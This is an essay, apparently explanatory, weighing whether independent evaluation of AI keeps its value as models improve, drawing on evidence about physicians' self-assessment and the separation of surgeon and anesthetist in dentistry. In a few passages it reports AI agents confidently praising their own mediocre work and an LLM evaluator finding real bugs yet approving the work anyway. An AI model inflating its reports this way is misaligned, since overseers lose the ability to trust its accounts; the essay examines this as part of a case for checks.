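# Does independent evaluation keep its value as AI models improve? The surgeon and anesthesiologist analogy and the case for institutional checks

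## What does the argument claim?

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence means that someone other than the developer tests an AI model or reviews the developer's claims about it. In self-assessment, the person, model or organisation that produced the work judges it. Self-assessment is the usual arrangement today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues 136 provisions in the AI rules of twenty mid-sized AI powers, including the United Arab Emirates. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice. Requirements for an outside evaluator tend to come from financial supervision or data protection rather than from AI law itself. Some developers think this is too weak. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments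 from the company that makes the Claude models, says, "Self-assessment is not enough."

One defence of that position is an analogy with older professions. Surgeons do not normally run the anesthesia for their own operations, and companies may not audit their own accounts. These rules apply even to the very competent. On this argument, judging one's own work is unreliable because the judge is also the one who did it, and that remains true as a surgeon or an AI model improves.

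The idea that no one should be judge in their own cause is much older than AI. Lawyers know it as *nemo iudex in sua causa*, a maxim with roots in Roman law and the English common law. James Madison explained in 1787 that such a judge's "interest would certainly bias his judgment" and might well corrupt his integrity. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the US Supreme Court cited those words when it struck down a West Virginia decision for apparent bias by a one-vote majority.

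### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent people still misjudge their own work.
2. The causes lie in their position: they were busy doing the work, they review it with the assumptions they used to do it, and they have something riding on the verdict.
3. Greater skill does not remove those causes.
4. The same causes act on AI models that grade their own output and on companies that evaluate their own models.
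5. Therefore separate evaluation keeps its value as AI becomes more capable.

The remedy is therefore a structural check, which depends on who evaluates the work and what powers they have, not on asking the worker to be careful or impartial. The blog essay *9 Judges, 2 Votes* puts it this way: "Independence is not an instruction. It is an architecture."

The argument depends most on premise 3. Many people would grant that experts sometimes misjudge themselves, but it is more contentious that they would keep doing so however good they became. The conclusion can be read weakly, as saying that a separate check never becomes worthless, or strongly, as saying that it is worth as much with an excellent worker as with a poor one. The premises support at most the weak reading, because a cause of mistakes that never goes away can still produce fewer and fewer of them.

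The opposing view is just as easy to set out:

1. A check earns its keep by catching errors.
2. More capable workers, human or machine, make fewer errors.
3. The check costs time and money whether or not it catches anything.
4. Therefore checks should fade as errors do, and at some level of skill they should go.

Someone who holds this view can agree that today's models evaluate their own work poorly and still expect the problem to go away. Requiring a check can also make a tool much less useful. Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, gave Michigan Law the example of a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work only if an ophthalmologist double-checks its answers. Such a tool would not help patients who have no access to a specialist.

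### Models and companies

Premise 4 covers two judges. At the model level, an AI model judges its own output or another model's. At the company level, a developer judges whether its own model is safe to release and decides how much of its reasoning to publish.

The simplest evaluations are tests with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark against a key. Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, have no key, so evaluators write a rubric that sets out scoring levels and the criteria for each. The grader may be a human or a large language model, known as an LLM judge. Expert graders are slow and expensive, as RAND notes, but existing LLM judges are biased and diverge from expert opinion, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. The standard precaution, recommended in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*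 (2026), is to compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

Developers also report on their own models. A system card accompanies a new model and summarises the tests, the results and the model's known limitations. A risk report gives the developer's overall view of how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's proposals, the developer would write both, and an outside organisation, called a third-party evaluator, would publish a review of the risk report.

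A sound answer at one level can leave the question at the other unanswered. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone evaluates a single component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to the public. The reverse also happens, as when a scrupulous company relies on an LLM judge that grades a model too leniently and publishes the result in good faith.

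### Four reasons for a check

Surgeons and company accounts need independent checks for somewhat different reasons. The case for a second clinician in the operating room starts from the difficulty of operating and watching the patient's breathing at the same time, and it doesn't require suspecting the surgeon of wanting to misreport the patient's oxygen level. Company accounts are audited in large part because the company may want to misreport them. The analogy combines at least four reasons for a check (divided attention, shared blind spots, conflicting incentives and the need to convince outsiders), and skill affects each of them differently.

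Divided attention limits how much one person can watch, so assigning a check to someone who already has another job recreates the problem. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes divided attention among doctors who use AI tools. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, so clinicians who are already short of time must treat the patient and oversee the algorithm at once. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from Price that rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight.

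Skill should help here, because practised tasks take less attention. An AI system can also start a second run that only checks the work. Some related limits have already disappeared. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks early as the text it was working with neared the maximum it could handle. Engineers had to clear that text and restart the model with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and Rajasekaran stopped using the restarts.

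A writer who has misunderstood the question will usually reread the answer with the same misunderstanding. Rajasekaran saw something similar in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. When asked to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even where a human could see it was mediocre. To address this, Rajasekaran split the job among three agents. One planned, another built the software, and the third clicked through the running product and graded it. Given a one-sentence request for a retro game maker, Opus 4.5 working alone produced a game in which nothing responded to the controls. The three-agent version was playable but cost more than twenty times as much.

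Separating the evaluator was not enough on its own. The evaluator was also a language model and tended to judge machine output generously. In early runs it would find a real bug and then approve the work anyway, and fixing this took several rounds of tuning. After Opus 4.6 came out, the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the new model handled well alone, but it still gave "real lift" on the parts at the edge of the model's ability. This is a small example of the opposing view, but people also give better models harder work, so the edge moves outward without disappearing. The evidence is one engineer's account of a few builds, and the first comparison added a planner along with the evaluator, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separate judgment.

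A separate judge helps with blind spots only if it has error independence, meaning that it does not tend to fail on the same cases as the worker. *9 Judges, 2 Votes* points out that an evaluator can work for a different company under a different contract and still make the same errors on the same items. This casts doubt on premise 2, because blind spots seem to depend less on position than the argument supposes. A worker can also discover its own blind spots without changing position, by using a different kind of evidence, such as running the code.

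Skill does not correct for conflicting incentives, because an able judge with a stake in the verdict is better at making a favourable verdict look sound. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading AI companies now largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Using outside evaluators does not remove the conflict if the developer picks them. Anthropic calls this risk "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best of them to developers at random.

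It is less clear how this reason applies to a model, which draws no salary and owns no shares. A model may favour certain kinds of answer because training rewarded them, but this could equally be called a blind spot.

The remaining reason is that outsiders need grounds to believe the verdict. Even if a company's self-assessment is accurate, complete and honest, a regulator or an insurer cannot tell it from a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues rest much of their case on this point. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries, and that publishing more is only a partial answer because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Greater skill at assessment does not solve the problem, since outsiders would have to take that skill on trust as well,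 but evidence they could check for themselves might. This reason does not depend on Premise 1, because outsiders would face the same difficulty even if the judge never made a mistake.

Greater skill could plausibly fix divided attention and reduce blind spots, but incentives and credibility would stay about the same. The opposing view is strongest when a check only has to catch errors. Rajasekaran, for example, wanted to know whether the software worked and had no regulator to persuade. Kalkar and colleagues favour independent verification but accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how the model is used rather than on the model itself. The same model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

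### The closest published statements

The surgeon comparison has no clear originator in writing on AI. The nearest published statement of the argument is in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who propose turning human experts' reasoning into standards that LLM judges can apply. They see a structural case for independent evaluation that "improvements in AI capability alone cannot resolve". They draw parallels with companies, which cannot audit their own financial statements, and drug makers, which cannot approve their own drugs. They argue that credible evaluation requires "visible independence" from the party being evaluated.

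Visibility and public accountability concern outsiders, so the passage supports a check on companies but leaves open whether a better model would judge its own output fairly. It also relies on an analogy and includes no test. Its authors have an interest in the conclusion because all of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this sort.

The same paper includes an experiment that could be taken for a test of the argument. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to devise schemes for rating the sources that chatbots cite in answers about the news. They compared both with a Claude-based judge that followed the experts' standards. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Codex's scheme reached 0.30 and Claude Code's reached 0.03. When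 rating the sourcing of a whole response, the guided judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts, and the other two did worse.

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capability alone is insufficient. But the unguided agents saw none of the experts' labels, and the study measured agreement with experts who applied the same standards the guided judge followed, so part of the gap was built in. The experiment also didn't compare weaker models with stronger ones or look at how a model rates its own work. It shows that expert guidance helps, but not whether a separate judge will still be needed as models improve.

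Another version of the argument comes from internal audit. Banks and other regulated firms often describe three lines of defence: staff who do the work carefully, risk and compliance teams who monitor them, and internal auditors who report directly to the board. Firms have internal auditors partly because people can miss faults of their own that everyone else sees. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge with much the same training as the model it grades may not be an independent check, because it looks more like staff reviewing their own work than like an audit.

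Organisational independence requires more than a separate department, because the party under evaluation must not choose, pay or control the evaluator. Internal auditors do not meet this standard, since the firm they audit pays them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that evaluators be free to use their own judgment about methods and findings, and to communicate the results without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so. A check on blind spots might need none of these conditions, only a judge that makes different mistakes, whereas a check on incentives needs most of them, along with evidence independence, which means records that the developer could not have altered unnoticed.

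## Does skill make people better judges of their own work?

The strongest version of the argument for separate evaluation is that people misjudge their own work regardless of competence. If that is true, experts and novices should misjudge their work about equally. If skill helps, experts should misjudge theirs less, and the argument then depends on whether they can tell where their remaining mistakes are.

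Much of the research is about doctors, because medicine relies heavily on self-assessment. Doctors in the United States must keep learning throughout their careers, but they largely decide for themselves what they need to learn.

### How doctors rate themselves

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated procedure or a supervisor's rating. The seventeen studies that qualified contained twenty comparisons. Thirteen comparisons showed little, no or an inverse relationship between the self-ratings and the outside measure, and the other seven showed a positive relationship.

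Individual results vary widely. In one study, 93 practising clinicians rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint and then injected a model knee. The more confident ones tended to do it worse (a correlation of −0.25, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one). Family doctors in New Zealand rated their knowledge of three common conditions, and their ratings correlated with their test scores at only about 0.2. But doctors who felt comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at diagnosing it.

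Several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately. Residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) who scored in the bottom quarter of a family medicine exam predicted their scores poorly. This suggests that skill helps. But Davis and colleagues also found that poor agreement was about as common in studies of experienced doctors as in studies of trainees. In the knee study, neither age nor experience correlated with how well clinicians judged their performance.

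The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the figure of thirteen out of twenty. Eight of the seventeen studies covered only trainees, and only one reported keeping the outside assessor unaware of the self-ratings. A low correlation can come from poor self-knowledge, but also from an unreliable exam or a group of doctors who are all about equally good.

Most of the studies also asked doctors how good they were in general, whereas a check has to find specific mistakes. In one very small study that looked at both, twelve residents assessed a patient for dementia and then rated their own performance. Their ratings matched the supervising doctors' on six of seven general items but on none of the seventeen specific ones. People may judge their overall performance fairly well and still be unable to say what they got wrong.

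In *Differences between resident self-assessments and faculty-assessments on Anesthesiology Milestones and associated factors*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2024) asked anesthesiology residents at a Beijing hospital to score themselves on 23 skills. Eight senior anesthesiologists scored the same residents, and neither group saw the other's scores. Across 88 evaluations of 64 residents, the average total score was 120.39 from the residents and 114.44 from the faculty.

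The average overestimate was 5%, but the individual gaps were much larger. The range covering about 95% of the evaluations ran from 56 points below the faculty total to 68 points above it. The direction of the error also varies across hospitals. Xu and colleagues cite one earlier study in which anesthesiology residents agreed closely with faculty and another in which they rated themselves lower than faculty did.

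Residents with master's degrees or doctorates came closer to the faculty scores on average than those with only a bachelor's degree. These averages alone don't show that learning improves self-judgment, because large errors in opposite directions can also average close to zero. Residents with bachelor's degrees overrated themselves by an average of 0.95 points per skill on a ten-point scale, while those with master's degrees underrated themselves by only 0.08, mainly because their errors cancelled out. The gaps varied more in the master's group, with a standard deviation of 1.84 against 1.54. Combining the average with the spread gives a typical error of about 1.8 points for both the bachelor's and master's groups, and 1.6 for those with doctorates.

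Third-year residents were not significantly more accurate than second-years. Exam rank also made no significant difference after Xu and colleagues adjusted for degree and other characteristics. The faculty scores are an imperfect measure, though, because the assessors may not have seen every resident use every skill.

### Judging a particular operation

*Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, a study of thirty specialists, comes closest to testing how experts judge specific work. The surgeon threads a cochlear implant's thin string of electrodes into the inner ear, and doing this gently limits the damage. Experience improved the surgery. Surgeons with fewer than 50 lifetime insertions did significantly worse than the others, and those with 501 to 1,000 did best.

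The surgeons' ratings of their own work were unrelated to its measured quality (correlation −0.08). They also could not tell which of their two insertions had gone better, even when they rated one at least three points (out of ten) higher than the other.

This second result is more informative. Self-ratings differed between countries, perhaps because people use rating scales differently, but a surgeon's habits with the scale should affect both insertions equally. The surgeons also did not need to know how good anyone else was to compare their own two insertions. Still, two insertions by the same person may differ very little, and the instruments may have detected differences that no surgeon could see or feel. In that case, a colleague watching the operation might have judged the insertions no better, and the surgeons would have needed a sensor.

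Some evidence also suggests that experience helps. *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a pilot study, compared trainee veterinary surgeons' ratings of their own technique with ratings by three experts. The less experienced trainees, the interns, agreed with the experts little better than chance (a kappa of 0 to 0.10). The residents agreed with them more closely (0.31 to 0.40) but still disagreed a good deal.

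Surgeons may misjudge an operation because they were busy performing it. If divided attention were the main problem, watching a recording afterwards should fix it. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies of this idea with 240 participants. Self-assessment improved in five of them.

Watching a benchmark, usually an expert's performance, improved the accuracy of self-assessment in three of the four studies that tried it, while watching a recording of oneself did so in two of eight. In a trial with 51 novices learning to examine the stomach with a camera, those who watched an expert became better judges of their own performance, and those who watched only themselves did not. The novices who watched only themselves could see the whole procedure on the recording but apparently didn't know what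 a good one looked like.

Experience may change what helps people judge their own work. When 26 surgical trainees, nearly all in their third to fifth years, performed an anti-reflux operation on anesthetised pigs, watching their own recordings made their self-ratings more accurate. Watching an expert afterwards brought no further improvement. Pattni and colleagues suggest that beginners need a standard to compare themselves with, while more experienced surgeons already have one and benefit from seeing themselves. That would be an advantage of skill, but only six of the 240 participants in their review were fully trained doctors, so it provides little evidence about experts.

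Comparing how well the same people judge themselves and others is a better test of whether position matters, because their skill is the same in both cases. *Enhancing nursing and other healthcare professionals' knowledge of childhood sexual abuse* (Adisa, Tyrrell and Allen, 2025) summarises a 2008 review by Colthart and colleagues, which found that learners judge their peers more accurately than themselves. This supports the idea that being the author of a piece of work makes it harder to judge, at least for learners.

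### The Kruger-Dunning effect and its critics

A well-known psychology study found that the least skilled people judge their own ability least accurately. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave university students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with other students. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, higher than only 12% of the others, but placed themselves at the 62nd.

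Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same knowledge to do a task well as to recognise when someone has done it well. A student who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and not notice that they are bad. On this account, people become better judges of their own work as they become more skilled, so it would be wrong to say that they judge it equally badly "regardless of competence".

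Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that the same pattern can appear even if skilled people have no special insight. They pointed to a combination of regression to the mean and most people's belief that they are better than average, which raises everyone's guesses. Regression to the mean happens when two measures are only loosely related, so people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. People with very low scores will therefore tend to guess closer to the middle, which looks like overestimation, and people with very high scores will seem to underestimate themselves. Luck adds to this, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day.

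In an invented example, everyone has the same rather poor insight into their own ranking, so for every 10 points a person rises in the actual ranking, their guess rises by only 2. In the first version, guesses average 50, so people do not overrate themselves on average. In the second, everyone adds 15 points to their guess because they think they are better than average.

| Group | Actual average percentile | Guess, no general overrating | Error | Guess, everyone adds 15 | Error |
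|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 47.5 | +10 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 52.5 | −10 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 57.5 | −30 | 72.5 | −15 |

If people don't overrate themselves on average, the bottom quarter guesses 30 points too high and the top quarter 30 points too low. If everyone then guesses 15 points higher, the bottom quarter is wrong by 45 points and the top quarter by only 15. The top quarter looks three times as accurate, but only because guessing higher brings people who rank high closer to their actual rank.

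So a chart like Kruger and Dunning's can't show on its own that unskilled people have less insight. The same problem weakens some of the evidence that experts judge themselves better, because several of the studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed sorted doctors by their results and then compared their self-ratings. It might also partly explain the veterinary residents' advantage over the interns.

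The objection doesn't show that self-assessment is reliable. The example works only because everyone's guesses are weakly correlated with their actual rank. Real correlations are often higher than the example's, but still modest. Davis and colleagues cite an analysis of student self-assessment across several fields, including law, engineering and medicine, that found an average correlation of 0.39 with outside assessment. By that figure, differences in outside ratings account for about 15% of the variation in self-ratings.

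A fairer test would sort people by one exam and measure their errors on another, so that a bad day on the first exam didn't distort the result. It would also check whether skilled people's guesses follow their actual results more closely, not just whether their average error is smaller. In the Beijing study, for example, the residents with master's degrees had a much smaller average error but weren't individually more accurate.

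### The bias blind spot

Research on biases in thinking also bears on whether ability brings self-knowledge. Most people say they are less prone to common biases than others are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) described fourteen biases to 661 Americans, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. Participants rated how much they and the average American showed each one. About 85% rated themselves less biased overall than the average American.

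The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias. Since bias mostly operates outside awareness, they find none and conclude that they are being objective.

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared people's blind spots with their reported scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test, and with measures of how reflective and open-minded their thinking was. People who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots. West and colleagues also tested them on the biases themselves and found that they were not generally less biased, so their larger blind spots did not just reflect an accurate belief that they were less biased than others.

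Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the comparison with 653 people in one experiment and 404 in another. They gave participants reasoning problems instead of relying on their memory of their SAT scores. In both experiments, ability correlated with the size of the blind spot at 0.20, a small effect accounting for about 4% of the variation between people.

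The second experiment also measured how biased people actually were on six tasks. People with more ability showed less bias on three of them, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. But their lower bias did not explain why they had larger blind spots. The size of a person's blind spot was also almost unrelated to how biased that person was, except on the halo effect, in which an attractive person seems better in other ways too.

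Scopelliti and colleagues got a different result for ability. The blind spot had no significant link with verbal SAT scores and a small negative one with maths scores (−0.13). People who did better on trick questions designed to reward careful thinking (−0.23) and people with more education also had somewhat smaller blind spots. General decision-making ability made little difference. The studies disagree about whether more able people have slightly larger or slightly smaller blind spots, but none found that ability comes close to removing them.

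The blind spot may be smaller than it looks. Participants usually read that people in general show a bias and then rate how biased the average person is. Mandel and colleagues point out that a high rating for others may just repeat that description, which gives participants no information about how biased they themselves are. In their first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and about half rated themselves above it. They also note that in an earlier study people mostly rated a parent as no more biased than themselves, which is hard to explain if people simply fail to see their own biases.

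Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training to reduce bias. If the blind spot is real, some of the people who most need an outside opinion may be the least likely to ask for one.

### What remains of the claim

"Regardless of competence" is too strong. Skilled people make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to overlook, and in some studies they also judge themselves somewhat more accurately. It is hard to say how much more accurately, because some of the apparent improvement is probably a statistical artifact. A more defensible claim is that skill reduces errors but doesn't reliably help people find the ones that remain. The cochlear surgeons are the clearest case, since their operations improved with experience, but they could not tell which of their own two operations was better.

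This weaker claim still matters, because experts who could see their remaining mistakes would need a check only when they asked for one. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about anesthesiologists, who must recognise when an emergency is beyond them and call for help. How safe it is to leave that decision to practitioners depends on how well they know their own limits.

The weaker claim does not show that the check has to come from another person. Expert videos helped novices see their own faults, and a sensor might do the same for a cochlear surgeon. But neither would do much about the bias that comes from having a stake in the verdict. These studies did not set out to measure that bias, which can affect auditors without their noticing.

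## What does the separation of surgeon and anesthesiologist show?

While a surgeon operates, a second expert, the anesthesiologist (anesthetist in British usage), keeps the patient unconscious, free of pain and alive. Finding the surgeon's mistakes is not the anesthesiologist's main job.

### What the anesthesiologist does

Before an operation, the anesthesiologist examines the patient, judges how risky anesthesia would be and plans which drugs to use. During the operation, they give those drugs and watch the patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. If any of these becomes abnormal, they change the dose, give fluids or other drugs, or take over the patient's breathing. They stay responsible until the patient has safely woken up.

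Giving anesthesia is hard to combine with operating, partly because nobody can control the depth of sedation exactly. *Office-based Anesthesia Provided by the Oral and Maxillofacial Surgeon*, a white paper from the American Association of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgeons, distinguishes four levels. Under minimal sedation a patient responds normally to speech, and under moderate sedation the patient still breathes without help. A deeply sedated patient is hard to rouse and may need help to keep the airway open. Under general anesthesia even pain does not wake the patient, who often needs help with breathing too. The same dose affects people differently, so a patient can slip into a deeper level than intended, and whoever gave the drugs has to be able to rescue them. There is less time to rescue children because their blood oxygen can fall quickly once they stop breathing.

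Problems may also arise when the surgeon has the least attention to spare. If a patient starts to bleed heavily, the surgeon has to find and close the vessel while someone else treats the falling blood pressure. A more practiced surgeon can close the vessel faster but still can't manage the blood pressure at the same time.

Anesthesiologists have a second viewpoint on the surgery, even though judging it isn't their job. They are there throughout, they can see how long the operation takes and how the patient copes, and they often work with several surgeons.

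### How Britain separated the two jobs

Dentists pioneered anesthesia. Horace Wells of Connecticut demonstrated nitrous oxide in 1845, and William Morton introduced ether a year later. In December 1846 the dentist James Robinson gave Britain's first general anesthetic, for a tooth extraction. In British hospitals, giving anesthetics generally became a job for doctors, but in dental practices the person pulling the tooth sometimes gave the anesthetic too.

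Early attempts to regulate anesthesia were mostly about who was qualified to give it. *New English Anesthetic Legislation* (Kirk, 1909) describes a draft law that would have fined anyone other than a qualified doctor for giving a general anesthetic. Frederick Collingwood, a former anesthetist at the National Dental Hospital, thought dentists could learn to give nitrous oxide safely. But he conceded in *Dentists and Anæsthesia* (1909) that this would tempt them to give the gas and operate at the same time, which he called "fraught with danger to the patient". According to *Recent Progress in Anæsthetics* (1910), a government committee soon recommended that dentists give no general anesthetic except nitrous oxide, and that every death under anesthesia be reported to a coroner.

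Operator-anesthetists, who do both jobs at once, continued to work in British dentistry for another seventy years or so. In March 1983, a member of Parliament asked the government to require a qualified anesthetist at every dental procedure under general anesthesia. The government refused, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. Instead, it supported the General Dental Council, which regulates dentists, in adding guidance on giving anesthetics to its disciplinary rules.

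Deaths with an operator-anesthetist stopped at about that time. *Deaths associated with dentistry and dental disease 1980-1989* (Coplans and Curson, 1993) lists four in England and Wales during the 1980s, all by the end of 1983, compared with thirteen in the previous decade. This suggests that the Council's rules worked, but it isn't conclusive, because deaths associated with dentistry were falling in general and the counts don't show how many dentists were still doing both jobs.

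The practice became impossible after 2000, when an expert group led by the government's chief medical and dental officers published *A Conscious Decision*. The group wanted dentists to use general anesthesia only when nothing else would do, and to make it as safe as possible. *Conscious Sedation in the Provision of Dental Care* recounts that, as a result, general anesthesia for dentistry was confined to hospitals with critical care at hand. Only anesthetists, including supervised trainees, could then give it, according to *Are Special Care Dentistry Services Prepared for a Global Disruption in Healthcare?*.

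By then the concern went beyond the dual role, since a separate anesthetist is little help without the right skills and equipment. Scottish Courts' *FAI Darren Denholm*, the record of a fatal accident inquiry, concerns a dental case in which the anesthetist and the dentist were different people. Its subjects include the qualifications of anesthetists and an anesthetics company's procedures for testing applicants and checking dental surgeries.

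### The American exception

In the United States, oral surgeons still commonly give deep sedation or general anesthesia while they operate. The dispute over this practice became much sharper after the death of Caleb Sears, a healthy six-year-old from California who needed an extra tooth removed. Cote, Brown and Kaplan (2021), in *The Single-Provider-Operator-Anesthetist Model for Dental Deep Sedation/Anesthesia*, write that a combination of sedatives stopped his breathing and his airway became blocked. The oral surgeon could not clear it, and nobody else in the office had the skills to help. Caleb's heart had stopped by the time the ambulance crew arrived.

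Anna Kaplan, one of the three authors, is Caleb's aunt and a doctor. She helped write a bill that would have required a separate provider, trained in anesthesia, for deep sedation and general anesthesia. Caleb's Law, which California passed in 2016, instead improved the reporting of deaths and hospitalisations. A second act followed in 2018 and set rules on monitoring children under 13. According to Cote and colleagues, the oral surgeons' lobby opposed the requirement for a separate provider, and the legislature wrote the dual role into law.

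The main American associations of pediatricians and pediatric dentists went further in their joint guideline. The 2016 version already called for an independent observer whose only job was to watch the child and who could help in an emergency. The 2019 version requires someone trained in anesthesia to give the deep sedation or general anesthesia. The operating dentist must also hold a current certificate in advanced life support for children, so that two people in the room can attempt a rescue. The guideline is professional advice, and dentists have to follow it only where state law requires it.

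The critics' case rests on what happens in the first minutes of an emergency. A surgeon working without another skilled clinician has to notice that the child isn't breathing, hold the airway open to get oxygen in, and then let go of it to give rescue drugs. An assistant may notice the problem sooner but be unable to do much about it. Cote and colleagues object in particular to a certificate for dental anesthesia assistants that requires 36 hours of internet study and no clinical training. They point out that its holders aren't skilled at starting an intravenous line and aren't licensed to draw up the drugs.

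AAOMS describes the same arrangement as a team of at least three people. The surgeon leads the team, an assistant helps with the operation, and a third person's only job is to monitor the patient. This person holds the patient's head to keep the airway open, watches the instruments, and immediately reports anything abnormal to the surgeon.

The association also emphasises the surgeon's training. Oral surgery residents spend at least 20 weeks on an anesthesia service and must give deep sedation or general anesthesia at least 300 times, including 50 times to children under 13. Qualified surgeons and their staff must practise handling emergencies every quarter and pass an office inspection at least every five years. Monitors need a certificate in basic life support, and AAOMS recommends that they work in an oral surgery office for six months before studying for the assistants' certificate. Because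 AAOMS only recommends this experience and doesn't require it, this doesn't fully answer the critics.

The reply also concerns access to care. AAOMS calculated from private insurance claims that oral surgeons gave 78% of the 8.9 million moderate or deep sedations and general anesthetics in American dental offices between 2018 and 2021. If every deep sedation needed a separate anesthesia provider, some patients might wait longer, pay more or go without treatment. Cote and colleagues do not estimate these effects.

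The best safety figures for the oral surgeons come from the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre. *Safety of Outpatient Procedural Sedation Administered by Oral and Maxillofacial Surgeons* (2021) reports 16 adverse events and no deaths in 17,634 sedations there over fifteen years. This is reassuring about common complications but much less so about rare ones. When nobody dies in *n* cases, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 5,900. The study also had no comparison group with a separate anesthesiologist, and results from a major medical centre may not apply to an oral surgeon's office whose only backup is an ambulance.

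Oral surgeons would lose work or income if the law required a separate provider, and anesthesiologists, who include two of the three critics, could gain some. But the two sides agree on more than their language suggests, since both want someone in the room whose only job is to watch the patient. They disagree about whether that person must also be able to act on what they see.

### Why the California figures settle nothing

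California's new reporting rules have not resolved the matter. The Dental Board of California's *Report on Pediatric Deaths Related to General Anesthesia in Dentistry* (2024) covers January 2017 to August 2023, during which the board received 516 incident reports. Of these, 215 concerned patients who went to hospital after sedation or anesthesia, and 28 concerned patients who died during or shortly after a dental procedure with sedation or anesthesia. These figures cover patients of all ages and everything from oral sedatives to general anesthesia.

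Only one of the 28 deaths involved a child under 13 who was under deep sedation or general anesthesia. It happened in June 2017, while a separate dental anesthesiologist was giving the anesthetic. The child developed a life-threatening heart rhythm and needed emergency drugs and defibrillation. An anesthesia expert reviewed the records for the board and concluded that the attending dentist had met the standard of care.

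The report doesn't include the number of procedures that went well, so readers can't calculate a death rate for each arrangement and compare the two. Without those rates, a defender of the oral surgeons can't rely on the fact that the only such death happened under the arrangement that the critics recommend, and a critic can't rely on the reply that 28 deaths are too many.

Suppose, for illustration, that dental anesthesiologists treated 20,000 children in this period, with one death, and oral surgeons treated 80,000, with none. One death in 20,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 790,000 and 1 in 3,600, using the usual 95% range. No deaths in 80,000 is compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 27,000. These ranges overlap, so either arrangement could be safer, or they could be equally safe.

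Denominators alone wouldn't be enough either, because the patients differ. According to AAOMS's national figures, oral surgeons treated 80% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who had deep sedation or general anesthesia, but only 41% of the 1- to 7-year-olds who needed sedation. Other providers therefore treated a larger share of the youngest children. If they also treated more children with serious illnesses, they could have a higher death rate even if their care was safer.

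A fair comparison would need very many similar patients having similar procedures. If 1 patient in 100,000 died under one arrangement and 2 in 100,000 under the other, researchers would need about 2.4 million cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are enough insurance claims for that, at least for adults, but someone would have to match them to deaths and to records of who gave the anesthetic. The argument for a separate anesthesiologist therefore rests mainly on how a rescue fails and on individual cases such as Caleb's. Those are good reasons for caution, but we can't use them to estimate how many lives a separate anesthesiologist saves.

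### The anesthetist who counted the deaths

An anesthetist did evaluate the surgeons in a British case from the same years as the decline of the dental operator-anesthetist. Stephen Bolsin joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988 and worked on open-heart operations on children. During these operations a machine takes over from the heart and lungs, and a long time on it is hard on the patient. Bolsin had worked at the Brompton, a specialist heart hospital in London. Compared with the operations he had seen there, the Bristol operations were slow and the children spent too long on the machine.

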